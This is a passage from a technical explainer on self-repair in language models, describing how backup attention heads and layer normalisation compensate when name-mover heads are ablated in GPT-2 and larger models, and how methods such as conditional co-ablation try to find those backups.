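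The interaction is zero for heads that contribute independently and negative if one head depends on the other. For example, if the second head has no effect without the first, and removing either lowers performance by 2, then removing both also lowers it by 2, so the interaction is −2.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that a head changed its behaviour. If two heads always wrote the same signal and a later feed-forward block needed only one copy, their interaction would be positive even though neither head responded to the loss of the other.

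Gong and colleagues measured the following damage to the name margin in GPT-2 small:

| Heads removed | Damage from removing each alone, summed | Damage from removing all together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If we treat each group as one unit, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing only the three name-movers together produces no such excess, so experiments on those heads alone would suggest that they hardly matter. About half of the original margin remains after removing all eleven heads, so other components must also support the correct name.

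### Repair without a backup

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had produced the backups, as Clark and colleagues had suggested for similar heads in BERT. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They removed one whole attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's score but now lowered it less.

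In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) took one head at a time on ordinary text and replaced its output with its output on an unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If the head's contribution falls by 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, across several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

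Some of this repair involves no other head at all. Before computing its final scores, a model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains:

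$$\Delta \text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{direct}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged across many layers. To avoid extreme values, they limited the share for each token to between 0% and 100%, which can push the average up because it raises every negative value to zero. The effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation shortened the residual stream on all the tokens where the head contributed most, while substituting an output from another text shortened it on 91% of them.

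Another part of the repair comes from components that normally work against the removed head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the scores of names that the model is about to predict. When the name-movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress, and they account for 39% of the self-repair on the name task. They restore part of the margin without performing the name-movers' function, so they are not duplicates.

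In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name in larger models. They then measured how much of the repair came from weaker suppression, from changes in all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and from normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 units of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and feed-forward blocks.

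They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the margin. The model with 410 million parameters repaired about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The model with 12 billion parameters repaired only about 0.12, because it had less suppression to release and its other heads compensated less. A second comparison removed heads that contributed about 0.8. In the smallest model, the other heads repaired about 80% of the loss that remained after suppression weakened, compared with about 9% in the largest.

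Chen and colleagues found better substitutes in larger Qwen2.5 models, but they rescaled the substitutes, while Gupta and colleagues measured what the model repairs by itself. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a larger model could have more potential substitutes and use them less.

### Do backups switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is gradual and reflects a dependence that already exists in the intact model. Instead of simply deleting a component, they varied its signal. A strength $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. If a later component responds gradually, its contribution to the correct answer follows a straight line:

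$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

A component that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some threshold.

They tested this in four language models that classified statements as true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same law. All seven had negative slopes, so they contributed more to the correct answer as the signal weakened.

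Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes "counterweights". A negative slope alone doesn't imply that a component normally opposes the correct answer, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do, although the name suggests it. A head with $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.8$ contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, as a backup would. Their result therefore describes how compensation grows, but doesn't establish whether the component does the same job as the one it compensates for.

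Measurements by Gong and colleagues also suggest a gradual response. They scaled down the name-movers' output in steps of a quarter and, at each step, measured the average damage from also removing a backup. The damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the backups sometimes move names on ordinary text, even when nothing has been ablated. In another experiment, they gave the backups the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. Plausibly, both groups respond to the same cue, and the name-movers' output signals to later heads that the name has already been moved. The experiment can't confirm this, because it removes everything the layers in between had written, not just the name-movers' output.

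### Conditional co-ablation

If backups do little in the intact model, a search for them has to compare the model before and after the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues do this with a score they call conditional co-ablation. Let $P$ be the set of main heads, $z$ the intact model's scores for all tokens, and $z_M$ the scores after removing the heads in $M$. The effect of removing a candidate head $u$ is

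$$\delta_u = z - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|P} = z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}$$

where $\delta_u$ is the effect in the intact model and $\delta_{u|P}$ the effect once the main heads are gone. The score measures how much the effect has grown:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|P}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(\delta) = \text{mean of } \delta^\top F \delta$$

$F$ is the matrix from the previous section, so $\mathcal{E}$ is about twice the KL divergence for small changes. A head that matters equally in both situations scores zero. Computing the score doesn't require the correct answer, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether a head has become more helpful or more harmful.

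#### What the intact model can hide

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be found by measuring each head separately in the intact model. Their proof constructs a simple model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The activations $a_b$ and $a_n$ are both 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The model's scores are

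$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

While the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 regardless of $a_b$, so removing $b$ changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula. Any score based on these activations, gradients and single ablations therefore gives both heads the same value. Without the main heads, the bracket equals $a_b$. Removing $b$ then makes the model lose all of $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

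They also prove that the change from $\delta_u$ to $\delta_{u|P}$ is the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the main heads. With three main heads, the sum has three pairwise interactions, three that involve $u$ and two main heads, and one that involves all four heads. Conditional co-ablation measures the total without computing each term.

#### Recovering the known backups

The test was whether the score would rank the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

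| Score | Compares | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the head | Intact model only | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate | Intact model only | 0.665 |
| Damage from removing the head | Model without name-movers only | 0.758 |
| AtP* | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two situations matters more than the choice of measure, since AtP* does almost as well when it uses both situations. An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds because there are just eight backups to find. Only four of them were among the top eight candidates, and about six were among the top 20.

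The labels favour any method that removes the name-movers, because Wang and colleagues found the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little, and three of them are known backups. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. Conditional co-ablation's high score is better evidence than single ablation's low score, which is partly a result of choosing heads that contribute little.

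To test whether removing any three heads would expose the same candidates simply by disturbing the model, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the margin, overall change in the predictions, and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an AUC of only about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the name-mover result either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the normalisation factors at their original values.

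#### Freezing the backups

To test whether the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. This lowered the margin by 0.57 more than removing the name-movers alone. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11 when their outputs were free to change, so other components probably compensated for part of the loss.

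Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random heads. But a large drop doesn't by itself show that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing the top eight heads by AtP* score in the intact model lowered the margin by 1.36, although none of them was a known backup.

#### Other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen either by conditional co-ablation or at random, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated random tokens. In all eight models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5.

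But conditional co-ablation's advantage over methods that use only the intact model largely disappeared. Averaged over model families, the factor was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for AtP*, although conditional co-ablation did better in five of the eight models. The test gives credit for any head that matters for induction, whether or not it takes over from another head, so it provides little evidence about dormant backups.

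A more direct test compared the scores with how much the margin fell when each head was frozen. It covered four kinds of main heads, including name-movers and induction heads. The rank correlation averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of 12 cases. Conditional co-ablation works well for the name task, but there is little evidence yet that it finds backups in general.

### Can similarity predict the backups?

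The proof about the intact model covers activations, gradients and single ablations, but not attention patterns or weights, so it doesn't rule out finding backup heads by their similarity to the main heads.

Gong and colleagues tried two such comparisons on the name task. The first, co-activation, is the correlation between the length of a head's output and the lengths of the name-movers' outputs. It reached an AUC of 0.93. The second is how much a head attends to the correct name from the final position. This attention averaged 0.19 for the backups and 0.03 for other heads, and it reached an AUC of 0.96, higher than that of conditional co-ablation.

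Much of this success comes from depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers, as are the name-movers. Ranking every head in those layers above all the earlier ones, with random order within each group, would give an AUC of 0.91. When Gong and colleagues considered only the last three layers, the AUC fell to 0.776 for co-activation and 0.788 for attention to the correct name, while conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909.

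Similarity in the intact model is therefore a useful but incomplete clue. The attention measure also uses only one entry of the attention pattern, and researchers have to understand the task to know which entry to use.

Whether head 10.6 looks like a name-mover can depend on the measure. In the intact model, it puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name, as a name-mover might, but its direct contribution to the margin is only 0.07. That contribution rises to 0.21 when the name-movers are removed.

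The question is still open for weights. Gong and colleagues list the Projection Kernel among their comparisons but report no result for it. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 8.10, one of the heads that steer the name-movers, has high Projection Kernel values with the queries of both name-mover 9.6 and backups 10.1 and 10.6. This fits the idea that name-movers and backups respond to the same cue.

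Ahmad and colleagues predicted the strength of compensation from weights by measuring how well the direction that the main component writes matches the directions that a later component reads, rather than by looking for similar components. Across the 81 components, this match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope $\gamma$. The match was about as closely related to the size of a component's effect in the intact model, so it may partly just identify influential components. Still, the result suggests that a component's ability to detect a missing signal may matter as much as its similarity to the head that wrote the signal.

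### Taking over one task

Even a head that is a perfect backup on the name task may not be a duplicate. Kissane and colleagues found that head 10.2, one of the eight backups, also copies digits and predicts the ends of web addresses. The name experiments don't show that the name-movers can do those jobs, or that 10.2 could replace them on other texts.

The relation may also be one-sided, because removing a head can affect later heads but not earlier ones, which never receive its output. The name-movers are in layers 9 and 10, while four of the backups are in layer 10 and two are in layer 11.

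Removing all eleven heads also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, by a KL divergence of 0.09, so at least some of them have other functions that the rest of the model doesn't fully replace. Removing the name-movers and repeating the freezing test on each of their other tasks would show whether the backups cover those functions too. If a backup restores the name margin but not performance on the other tasks, it shares only one role with the name-movers, and a model that kept it in their place would still do worse on those tasks.
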